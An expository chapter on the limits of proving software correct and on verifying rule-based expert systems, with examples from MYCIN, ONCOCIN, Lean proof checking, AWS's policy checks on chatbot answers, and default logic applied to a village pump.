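Sixteen cases are few enough to try one by one. For larger programs, computer scientists sometimes try to prove mathematically that the program meets its specification in every case. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that such a proof establishes much less than the word "correctness" suggests. Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a congress of physicians against nuclear war, and its main example is a false alarm.

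On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who conferred about the threat thought an attack very unlikely because international tensions weren't especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

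Smith's argument starts from the fact that every program depends on a model. Before writing a program to administer drugs, for example, its designers must decide what to represent, such as the patient's weight, and what to ignore, such as the patient's taste in music. They then use that model to write a specification, which describes what the program should achieve, and the program, which describes how to achieve it step by step. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Because both descriptions rely on the same model, the proof doesn't test whether that model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call this "relative consistency".

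A specification can also fail to capture what its writers wanted. Smith imagines a program that takes a number C and must produce two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. Someone writes it, proves it correct and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. If the writers then rule out 1, the program might return -1 and -14.

The program at Thule worked correctly according to its model, but the model left out the moon. Smith sees no reason to think that a specification and a proof would have revealed this. P1 to P5 leave out the village's valve in the same way. They mention only a motor, its power supply, a flow path, a pressure and a filter, so a proof that the engine follows them will contain nothing about a valve. Simulated breakdowns wouldn't expose the omission either if the mechanic built the simulation from the same list of parts.

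Smith did think such proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces people to state their model explicitly, which often reveals bugs. Smith also thought some subjects fit a model better than others, and counted bacteremia, the first infection MYCIN's builders worked on, among the relatively systematic ones.

### Objections

All this seems to be true of any software, and of applied mathematics in general. The logician Barwise argued this in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), replying to the philosopher James Fetzer, who had argued that nobody can prove mathematically how a physical machine will behave. According to Barwise, a theorem applies to the world only if its axioms are true or its model fits closely enough, and we usually can't prove that. Applied mathematics still works, because axioms are often close to the truth and models are often good. Unless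 computers are peculiar in some way, a proof about a program deserves as much trust as any other piece of applied mathematics. Barwise adds that models of computers are better than most.

This is a good defence of proofs about computers, which engineers build to behave like their models. It is a weaker defence of expert systems, because nobody designed blood infections to follow MYCIN's rules or laid the village's pipes to match P2. A sorting program only has to put a list in the machine in order, so a specification can cover nearly everything its users want. An expert system's output is a claim about a patient or a pump, and an accurate model of the computer does not support that claim. Smith's argument applies to all software, but far more is left unproved when a program gives advice about the world.

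Human experts also reason from beliefs that may be false. P2 came from the mechanic, and a mechanic who heard the same three facts over the telephone might well have recommended cleaning the filter. Smith accepts the comparison and writes that people should be as uneasy about requiring a person to decide within seconds whether to launch a nuclear attack as they are about leaving the decision to a computer.

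But people can often go beyond the facts they are given. The people who assessed the Thule alarm considered where Khrushchev was, which radar does not measure. A mechanic standing beside the pump can see the position of the valve handle. Smith points out that people call each other reliable rather than correct, and expect a reliable person to recognise when instructions no longer fit the situation. R1's builder, John McDermott, complained that some supporters thought of R1 as a program rather than an expert. *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1990) quotes his explanation of the difference: finished programs have no bugs by definition, but "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." R1 continued to improve, as an expert would, but only because people kept correcting its rules.

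The strongest practical objection is that P2 is a rule of thumb, and nobody meant it as an exact truth. If a clogged filter causes 95 out of 100 breakdowns of this kind, and opening the housing takes ten minutes, P2 is an excellent rule. The sensible test would then be how often its advice is right.

That is a fair test of whether to use the system, and the argument by premises can help with it. Suppose that in all the breakdowns where the engine diagnoses a clogged filter, the entered facts are accurate, and that P1 is true in 95% of these cases and P2 in 90%. At worst, the two rules fail on different breakdowns, which leaves 85% in which both are true and the diagnosis must be right. In general, the share of wrong conclusions can't exceed the sum of the premises' failure rates. With ten rules that are each true 95% of the time, the argument guarantees only that at least half the conclusions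 are right, though the real figure may be much higher because failures can overlap.

A success rate, however, describes past cases, and applies to new ones only if they are similar. If the village fitted its valve last month, P2's earlier record is a poor guide. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, explains that the builders counted the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if the experts all turned out to be wrong. They did not judge it by results because patients sometimes die despite the best available treatment and sometimes recover despite the wrong drug. But in the MYCIN trial, a pair of evaluators disagreed on average about 4 times in 10 over whether a treatment was acceptable. A success rate measured against experts is evidence that the program agrees with them, and it takes a further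 premise to conclude that its answers are true.

### Proof checkers

Relative correctness is very valuable when the rules are few, people understand them well, and the question is itself formal. Smith noted that mathematics is special in this respect because it studies models and abstract structures, which leaves little gap between model and world.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel is the part that checks them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. Hales also cites a 1997 paper showing that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, can be translated into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of this logic can be translated back into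 set theory with some extra axioms. A user who doubts one of Lean's rules can therefore consult a large body of work on whether such rules are sound, while a user who doubts P2 has to examine pumps.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, Lean users, including the maintainers of its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), though nobody could have read it in that time.

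They relied on four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out that month in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year before the proof.
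- The code must compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code must prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and confirmed that they were the same.
- The proof must be valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last three are matters of verification, but the first is closer to validation because it compares a formal text with what people mean. Buzzard shows how easily the two can differ by giving a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole-number solutions of *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ*. The version looks right and compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a = b = c = 0* makes it false. An expert would notice this at once. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check, since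 it depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. When the Xena post appeared, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the most complicated groups.

Premise 3 can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if each even number N is halved and each odd N is replaced with 3N + 1. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug. De Moura (2026) reported in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of the kernel bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the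 episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that the statements it accepts can't contradict one another. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, so it too is relative, but most mathematicians already make that assumption. The checks on the Riemann proof included con-leche, which leaves very little room for doubt.

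### Checking a language model against written rules

A bank or an employer may want similar assurance about a chatbot, because large language models can give fluent but false answers about, say, who qualifies for parental leave. Several tools from 2025 and 2026 turn a written policy into logical rules, very similar to those of an expert system, and check the model's answers against them. But these tools must first translate ordinary language into logic, so the argument needs an additional premise, that the translation is faithful.

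Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one such tool, called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the tool extracts variables and mostly if-then rules from it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example: if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, then the employee is eligible for parental leave. Suppose a full-time employee of 18 months asks about leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. The tool proceeds in two steps:

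1. Several language models translate the exchange into logic. The question supplies two premises (the employee is full-time and has worked for 18 months), and the answer supplies a claim (the employee is eligible). The tool calculates a confidence score from how many of the models agree on the meaning.
2. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, tests the claim against the rules. Here the claim follows from them, so the result is VALID.

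According to AWS's documentation, the first step "may contain errors", but the second is mathematically sound, so its result is right if the translation is right. The rules are also translated, from the handbook, and the customer has to review that translation. Suppose the handbook means that *only* full-time staff with more than 12 months' service qualify. The example rule makes those staff eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else. If the chatbot told an employee with six months' service that they were eligible, the rule would neither prove nor contradict the claim. The solver would therefore return SATISFIABLE, when the result should be INVALID under the handbook's intended meaning.

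The documentation includes an example similar to the shut valve. The tool may label "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" as VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. It will probably list the fake note as something it couldn't translate. Anyone who reads that list gets more warning than the pump engine gave.

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Even if that accuracy is typical, the figure doesn't show how often the tool passes a wrong answer. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a study of a similar system, gives some idea of how translations into logic go wrong, and how often. The researchers had a language model translate steps of reasoning about computer programs, and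 checked its work by hand. The model occasionally left out a condition that the reasoning relied on, such as a limit on a variable that an earlier step had established.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared 950 translations with reference versions. Language models had produced the translations from 197 problems. (Several of the paper's authors work at AWS, so it isn't independent of the company.) In 260 cases, or 27%, the translation wasn't logically equivalent to the reference but led the solver to the same verdict, so the verdict alone couldn't reveal the error. A translation might replace "greater than" with "less than" and still describe something possible.

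Agreement among translations helps identify faithful ones, but it isn't enough. Singh and colleagues measured how often different methods would rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one. Guessing would score 50%. A vote among five samples scored 86%, and a language model they had trained to judge translations scored 96%. AWS's confidence score also depends on agreement, but among different models, which may share fewer mistakes.

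Clearer policies help too. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that reviews contracts against company policies. Giving a language model an explicit version of each rule along with the original wording raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, before any solver was involved. Much of the difficulty lay in turning vague language into definite conditions, a task knowledge engineers used to do with specialists.

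*FOL-Proof* (2026) treats the translation premise more cautiously. It translates each sentence a second time, using fixed grammatical and logical rules instead of a language model for the final conversion, and uses a solver to test whether the two translations are equivalent. If the search is incomplete or the sentence contains a construction the program can't handle, it gives no verdict, and a person has to compare the sentence with the formula.

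## Conflicting, redundant and missing rules

The caretaker found the fault in P2 by opening the filter housing. Other faults lie in how the rules fit together, so examining the rules alone can reveal them. If two rules give opposite results in the same case, at least one of them is wrong about that case, and a program can detect this just by comparing them.

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes what was probably the first program to check a set of rules for defects. The program looked for four kinds, which the table illustrates with rules for a pump that fills a tank.

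| Defect | Definition | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules succeed in the same situation, with conflicting results | IF the motor is hot, THEN stop the motor | IF the tank is empty, THEN keep the motor running |
| Redundancy | Two rules succeed in the same situation, with the same result | IF the motor is hot AND the tank is full, THEN stop the motor | IF the tank is full AND the motor is hot, THEN stop the motor |
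| Subsumption | Two rules have the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other covers all its cases | IF the motor is hot, THEN stop the motor | IF the motor is hot AND the tank is full, THEN stop the motor |
| Missing rule | A situation calls for a result, and no rule gives one | IF the tank is full, THEN stop the motor | IF the tank is half full, THEN leave the motor as it is |

Neither rule in the last pair covers an empty tank. The first pair could run for years without trouble, until the motor overheats while the tank is empty.

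Suwa and colleagues regarded conflict as the only one of the three defects involving a pair of rules that is certain to be an error. A duplicate does no harm until someone corrects one copy and forgets the other, except in a system with certainty factors, where it makes the system count the same evidence twice. Subsumption may be deliberate if the builder wants a general rule to fall back on when a more specific one fails.

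### The ONCOCIN checker

The program checked the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Each treatment had a written protocol that specified when the patient should come in, which drugs to give, and when to change the dose. ONCOCIN stored these instructions as rules without certainty factors. Once a rule had supplied a value, such as a dose, the engine tried no other rules for that value.

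The checker first sorted the rules into sets that supplied the same value in the same context. For each set, it listed every condition the rules mentioned, built a table with a row for each combination of their values, and worked out which rules applied in each row. The published example concerns the dose of cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules depend on three conditions with two values each, so there are eight combinations.

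| Combination | Do blood counts allow an unreduced dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80; 76 (default) | no problem |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667; 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | 76 (default) | no problem |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82; 76 (default) | no problem |
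| C6 | no | no | yes | 600; 69 | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | 76 (default) | no problem |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing rule |

The conflict in C6 is the most worrying result. Rule 600 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square meter of body surface or the previous dose, whichever is smaller. Rule 69 starts from the same figure but reduces it because of the patient's blood counts. Every patient in C6 has counts that call for a reduction, so rule 600 looks wrong, though the checker can't determine that. Without the checker, the conflict could easily have gone unnoticed, because ONCOCIN would have used whichever rule it tried first and never reached the other.

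Rules 667 and 67 both start with a dose of 250 milligrams and reduce it based on the blood counts. If the starting dose in the protocol changed and a programmer updated only one of the two rules, the redundancy would become a second conflict.

Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses in the same situation. Rule 80 sets the dose at 250 milligrams, while rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose. But rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only after all the normal rules for that dose have failed. In C1 rule 80 succeeds, so ONCOCIN doesn't try rule 76. Rule 76 has only one condition, about the blood counts, so it matches four of the eight combinations, but it determines the dose only in C3 and C7.

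The checker drafted the missing rules for C4 and C8 in English and left the dose blank for a cancer specialist to fill in. The two combinations differ only in whether this is the first chemotherapy cycle, so a single rule might cover both.

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1984), a revised version of the paper, describes how the builders used the checker while developing ONCOCIN. The checker found rules that the specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and duplicates, usually because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Once it proposed a rule for a combination that made no sense, and while discussing why, the team realized that several separate yes-or-no items were really different values of one item. Specialists and engineers both found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.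 The chapter gives no count of the errors.

### Larger rule bases

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows in the table, so ten conditions give 1,024 rows and twenty give 1,048,576. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its rules were already divided by drug and treatment, but many rule bases don't divide so neatly. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) survey five checkers in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*. They mention two of their own rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules supplied values for the same item.

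CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, avoided the full table. It looked for defects including redundant, conflicting and subsumed rules, and rules that form a loop (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*). According to Preece and colleagues, CHECK compared the rules two at a time, recording how their IF parts were related, how their THEN parts were related, and whether one rule's conclusion could satisfy a condition of the other. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, or 4,950 for 100 rules, however many conditions they contain.

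CHECK gained this speed by looking for values that no rule used instead of searching for missing combinations of values. If a tank can be full, half full or empty and no rule mentions an empty one, CHECK could report that. But if one rule covers a full tank with a hot motor and another covers an empty tank with a cool motor, CHECK would not detect that a full tank with a cool motor has no rule, because each of those values appears in some rule.

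Comparing pairs of rules also misses defects that involve three or more. In DISPLAN, a program for planning patients' care in the British health service, one rule concluded that lucid patients have no problem with their mental state. A second rule made the assessment of mental state irrelevant for lucid patients, and a third concluded that an irrelevant category presents no problem. The second and third together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), explain that the developers had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without fully revising the older rules.

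A checker has to follow whole chains to find such cases. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, worked out the smallest sets of entered facts that would lead to each conclusion. With P1 to P5, "filter clogged" would have one such set: no flow, motor running, inlet pressure low. If the same three facts also led to "filter not clogged" through another chain, KB-Reducer would report a contradiction even if the two chains had no rule in common.

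Each fact can appear in a set as true, appear as false, or be absent, so n facts allow up to 3ⁿ sets. With 25 facts, that is about 850 billion. Ginsberg argued that real rule bases would rarely come near this limit, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished all those cases. On a real base of 570 rules, KB-Reducer generated 35,000 sets and took 10 hours of processor time, which is slow but acceptable for a program that can run unattended.

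COVER, from Concordia University in Montreal, both checked chains and searched for missing rules. To limit the search, it combined only items that the existing rules connected, and it tried small combinations first. If no rule dealt with a certain pair of values, COVER reported that pair and didn't list every larger combination that contained it. For one base of 144 rules and 49 items, each with three possible values, it generated about 11,000 combinations. The Stanford method would have needed 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, which would take more than seven billion years at a million combinations a second.

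Because of the first shortcut, COVER might not check for a missing rule that depends on two items if the knowledge engineer never connected them in any rule or chain.

### What the checkers found

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems that their developers had already tested and delivered. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* (1998) gives counts for four of them, which contained between 170 and 1,060 rules or similar objects. In total, COVER found 27 cases of redundancy, 54 of conflict, 4 of circular reasoning and 33 of missing knowledge in these four systems. Forty of the conflicts were in DISPLAN.

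These are counts of suspicious patterns, some of which were harmless and others plainly mistakes. A fault-finding program for NASA had a rule that could never fire because it required one control setting to be off while the gyroscope was on, which was impossible. The first condition should have read "on", and someone later corrected it. In DISPLAN, the question of whether a homeless patient was going home could have only one answer, but one rule set it to "no" and another to "irrelevant".

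Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1994) that simple tests of whether the parts of the rule base connect, such as whether anything could satisfy a given condition, found the highest percentage of faults. The same review mentions that Boeing had used a later version of KB-Reducer on seven of its systems and found a variety of faults.

None of this shows how many faults the tools missed. To measure that, researchers have to plant known faults and count how many are found. Researchers at the University of Minnesota did this with a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing, planting faults at three stages of its development. A simple checker that compared pairs of rules found 38% of the faults from the specification stage, 27% of those from design and 19% of those from implementation. Testers who ran cases based on the system's intended functions found 75%, 92% and 62%, respectively.

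That is a poor result for the checker, though Preece points out that the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rare in industry, and that the checker was of the most basic kind. The result is still what one would expect, because a wrong number in a dosage rule makes the rule false but may not make it conflict with any other rule, so comparing rules may not reveal the error.

In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), Preece, Talbot and Vignollet made three faulty versions of a 207-rule system that monitored satellite batteries, planting about 25 faults in each. They tried a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a tool that ran test cases. Each found faults that the other two missed, which is a good reason to use all three. Because the study used only three versions of one system, it is weak evidence of how the tools would rank on other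 systems.

### What a contradiction does at run time

Suppose nobody runs a checker, and working memory ends up with both "the filter is clogged" and "the filter is not clogged". In classical logic this is a disaster, because any statement at all follows from a contradiction. The proof takes four lines:

1. The filter is clogged.
2. The filter is not clogged.
3. The filter is clogged or the pump runs on milk. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.)
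4. The pump runs on milk. (Line 3 offers two possibilities, and line 2 rules out the first.)

Any other sentence could replace the one about milk. Logicians call this explosion. Both steps are valid, but lines 1 and 2 can't both be true.

An engine running the pump rules would never reach line 3, because it adds only what is in the THEN part of some rule, and milk does not appear in any rule. The contradiction therefore does less damage than in logic, but it can be harder to notice. Unless someone has specified that the two facts exclude each other, the engine may treat them as unrelated. It then uses one rule to recommend cleaning the filter and another to search for a different fault.

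With production rules, the user may not see even that much. The engine uses its selection policy to pick one of the competing rules, and that rule's action may remove a fact the other needed, as happened with the spare filter. The advice looks the same as if the rules had agreed.

One remedy is to give the rules explicit priorities. ONCOCIN tried three classes of rules in order: "initial" rules, which supplied values by definition, then normal rules, then defaults. Priorities make the outcome predictable, but they can be wrong. Giving rule 600 a higher priority than rule 69 would end the conflict in C6, but every such patient would then get the unreduced dose.

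Priorities can also hide knowledge. Bell Canada had a fault-finding program with one rule for four particular warning lamps and another for three of the same four. When all four were lit, both rules matched but gave partly different instructions about which cards to replace. The program worked because its engine tried rules in the order they appeared, and the four-lamp rule came first. Nothing in the rule base recorded that the order mattered. Preece and Shinghal suggested adding a condition to the second rule that the fourth lamp is off. This would have made the order irrelevant but the rules more complicated, and the developers left them unchanged.

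In truth maintenance, the engine records the rule and the earlier facts that produced each fact it derives. When two facts contradict each other, the engine can trace both back to the rules and facts they depend on, withdraw one of those, and then withdraw every conclusion that has lost its support.

For the pump, the mechanic could add an assumption to P2: IF the flow path is obstructed AND the inlet pressure is low AND the inlet valve is open, THEN the inlet filter is clogged. The engine assumes the valve is open unless it has evidence to the contrary. On the morning when somebody has shut the valve, it again concludes that the filter is clogged. The caretaker opens the housing and enters "filter not clogged". The engine traces "filter clogged" back to the assumption about the valve and withdraws the assumption, the diagnosis and the advice to clean the filter. It keeps "flow path obstructed",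 which came from P1 and doesn't depend on that assumption.

This worked because the mechanic had already thought of the valve and marked its position as an assumption. With the original P2, the contradiction alone doesn't show which report or rule is false, so the engine has to follow a policy or ask a person which to reject. If the pressure reading is wrongly discarded, the memory becomes consistent again, but the false rule stays in place and can mislead the caretaker next time.

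The records also take up memory and time. In 1986, Johan de Kleer published a version called assumption-based truth maintenance. It keeps all the smallest sets of assumptions that support each conclusion, so a program can compare several possible explanations at once. KB-Reducer's method is based on de Kleer's, so it also carries the risk that the number of sets will grow explosively.

### False rules and meaningless gaps

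A set of rules can pass every one of these checks and still be dangerous. Take two rules:

- IF the motor is hot, THEN keep it running.
- IF the motor is not hot, THEN stop it.

The two rules never conflict, neither repeats the other, and together they cover every case, so a checker would approve them even though they would burn out the motor. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all checking programs, because they inspect only the existing rules and have no access to knowledge about the real world. Van Soest, in *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* (1986), calls well-formed rules that misrepresent the world "empirical problems" and leaves most of them for experts in the subject to find.

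Checking programs also raise false alarms because they lack information about which combinations of conditions are realistic. The Stanford program assumed that every combination needed a rule. Suwa and colleagues point out that such a program would report missing rules for pregnant males and alcoholic infants. COVER, which checked the Bell Canada program, reported a missing rule for a case in which the technician had replaced a fuse that had not blown.

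The pump rules, P1 to P5, give advice in only four of their sixteen possible cases. A checker that requires advice in every case would report the other twelve as gaps. In eight of them water is flowing, so the caretaker presumably needs no advice. In another, the motor is running with the power off, which should be impossible. That leaves three real gaps. In two, the power is off and the motor has stopped. In the third, the motor runs and the inlet pressure is normal, but no water comes out.

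Sorting the twelve takes someone who knows pumps, but that person shouldn't have to do it again after every change to the rules. Several later checkers therefore let an expert declare that certain facts can't occur together. One was EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, gives the example of two rules, one concluding that anything new and big is expensive and the other that anything broken and big is not. They contradict each other only for something new, big and broken. EVA was designed to ask the developer whether such a thing could exist and, if the answer was no, to store that as a constraint.

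The stored answer is a claim about the world, so it can also be false. If the mechanic declares that the motor can't run with the power off, and the village later buys a generator, the checker will keep skipping the cases that now need rules.

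## Situations the rules do not describe

ONCOCIN lacked rules for some combinations of conditions, but its other rules mentioned each of those conditions, so a program could find the gaps by comparing rules. That can't work when no rule mentions the concept that matters. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (John McCarthy, 1984) describes such a case in MYCIN.

### The cholera case

If a user entered that a patient had *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed the drug would kill the bacteria but expected the patient to die of cholera first. Cholera causes severe diarrhea, and patients can die of dehydration within hours, so the urgent treatment is to replace the lost water and salts.

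One would expect this advice from MYCIN's rules, because its goal rule could choose only among drugs that act on microorganisms, and tetracycline acts on the cholera bacterium. Every rule in the chain may therefore have been true of this patient. The conclusion is also true if it means only that tetracycline is a good drug against this organism, but a physician would read it as a plan for treating the patient.

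McCarthy blames the program's ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. A specialist could not have added the rule "if the disease can kill before the drug works, treat the symptoms first" because MYCIN had no terms to express it. Even patients weren't fully part of the ontology. The program held facts about the current patient but never compared one patient's infection with another's, so it would have been hard to modify MYCIN to learn from its own cases.

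New bacteria caused a more obvious failure. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so a physician who typed in the bacterium's name got the message "unrecognized response" and could see that the case was outside the program's range. The cholera bacterium, however, was in MYCIN's vocabulary, so the program produced a normal-looking recommendation.

MYCIN also had a default for infections that its rules didn't cover. In the late 1970s it could treat bacteremia, meningitis and cystitis (a bladder infection). When a user asked how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia, the program printed a notice that its knowledge base was incomplete and that it would treat all other infections like bacteremia. It then listed drugs for that organism in the blood, with penicillin and ampicillin as first choices. This is a reasonable guess for pneumonia, since a drug that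 kills an organism in the blood will often kill it in the lungs too, but a bad one for cholera, where the danger comes from losing fluid. Physicians who saw the notice had to judge for themselves whether the default suited the infection.

McCarthy calls such programs brittle because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations. A brittle program fails sharply, often without warning, on cases its rules weren't written for. The pump rules failed this way on the morning of the shut valve.

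McCarthy didn't think the cholera case made MYCIN useless, because a physician would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. He asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some would have accepted this if somebody kept the program up to date. Others thought it nowhere near ready, because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots. But relying on the physician's judgment works best when the physician already knows the disease and so least needs advice.

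### When missing information counts as "no"

A program also has to handle facts that nobody has entered. Under the closed-world assumption, if a statement A doesn't follow from the rules and facts, the program adds "not A". The usual method is negation as failure, in which the engine tries every way of deriving A and, if they all fail, proceeds as if A were false.

It can be sensible to treat a statement as false because the system can't derive it. Suppose a complete flight timetable lists flights to Singapore at 9:00 and 14:00. It doesn't state that there is no flight at 11:00, since ruling out every other time would take countless lines. A traveller can still conclude that no flight leaves at 11:00, because the airline lists all its flights. In general, if every true statement of a certain kind is derivable, then any statement of that kind that isn't derivable is false. This argument depends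 on the premise that the list is complete, which the engine can't check and which a single unlisted charter flight would make false.

Sometimes the law makes the assumption safe. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, recall that in 1986 a team led by Marek Sergot turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program that used negation as failure. Under that Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Because the Act makes this result depend on a lack of proof, a program can apply it by checking that nobody has shown the contrary, without establishing who the parents are.

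An expert system might use the rule "IF penicillin suits the infection AND the patient is not allergic to penicillin, THEN give penicillin." A patient who has never been tested for the allergy may still have it, and the second condition would then be false.

| What the record holds | Engine with negation as failure | Engine that keeps "unknown" separate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic | withholds penicillin | withholds penicillin |
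| Patient is not allergic | gives penicillin | gives penicillin |
| Nothing about allergy | gives penicillin | asks, or waits for a test |

Negation as failure can also make the advice depend on an arbitrary choice of words. Suppose the laboratory hasn't yet tested whether ampicillin works on a patient's bacteria. If the programmer chose to record test results under "resistant to ampicillin", the engine fails to derive resistance and treats the bacteria as sensitive. If the programmer chose "sensitive to ampicillin", the engine treats the same bacteria as resistant.

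MYCIN avoided this by letting rules test whether something was unknown. One rule covered meningitis caused by *Haemophilus influenzae*, since some strains had become resistant to ampicillin. If nobody knew whether the patient's strain was sensitive, and allergies permitted, the rule favored combining ampicillin with chloramphenicol. The rule came with a note that the physician should stop one of the two drugs once the results came back. MYCIN also asked about allergies, although a patient who has never taken penicillin may answer "no" without knowing whether they are allergic to it.

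The closed-world assumption can even produce a contradiction. If the mechanic reports that the filter is clogged or the valve is shut, a program can't prove either statement from that report alone. If it applies the assumption to both, it will conclude that the filter isn't clogged and the valve isn't shut, which contradicts the report.

### The qualification problem

On a hot afternoon, the village pump stops because its motor has overheated and tripped the thermal cut-out, a safety switch that disconnects a hot motor. The caretaker reports that there is no flow, the motor is not running and the power is on. The system applies P4 to conclude that the motor has failed and P5 to recommend replacing it. The motor only needs an hour to cool and someone to press the reset button.

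The mechanic can repair P4 by adding the condition that the cut-out has not tripped. But a stone may have jammed the pump, a mouse may have chewed through a cable, or somebody may have switched the pump off at the control box. Each of these requires another condition. Nobody can list all the exceptions to a practical rule, a difficulty McCarthy called the qualification problem.

Even a very long list would cause trouble, because P4 applies only when all its conditions are met. The caretaker would have to rule out the stone, the mouse and everything else on the list before getting any advice. The mechanic could write one general condition, "and nothing else is stopping the motor", but the caretaker couldn't confirm it without knowing what else might be stopping the motor. People manage by assuming things are normal until they have reason to think otherwise.

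### Withdrawing a conclusion

Raymond Reiter published a formal version of this habit, default logic, in 1980. A default has three parts, written *prerequisite : justification / conclusion*. If the prerequisite holds, and the justification is consistent with everything else the program accepts, the program may draw the conclusion. As a default, P4 becomes:

no flow, motor not running, power on : cut-out not tripped / motor failed

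The program doesn't have to prove that the cut-out hasn't tripped. It only needs to have no conclusion or fact to the contrary.

| | First report | After the caretaker opens the control box |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | no flow; motor not running; power on | the same three; cut-out tripped |
| Is "cut-out not tripped" consistent with them? | yes | no |
| Does the default apply? | yes | no |
| Conclusions | motor failed; replacement advised | none |

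The new fact has removed two conclusions. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where anything that follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added. Logicians therefore call default reasoning nonmonotonic. Default logic specifies which conclusions a program should hold, while truth maintenance, described earlier, gives the program the records it needs to withdraw conclusions.

The mechanic can handle many exceptions by changing the justification to "nothing unusual is affecting the motor" and writing a short rule for each exception, such as "IF the cut-out has tripped, THEN something unusual is affecting the motor". The mechanic can add a rule for the jammed pump later without editing P4, and the caretaker doesn't have to rule out every exception before getting advice.

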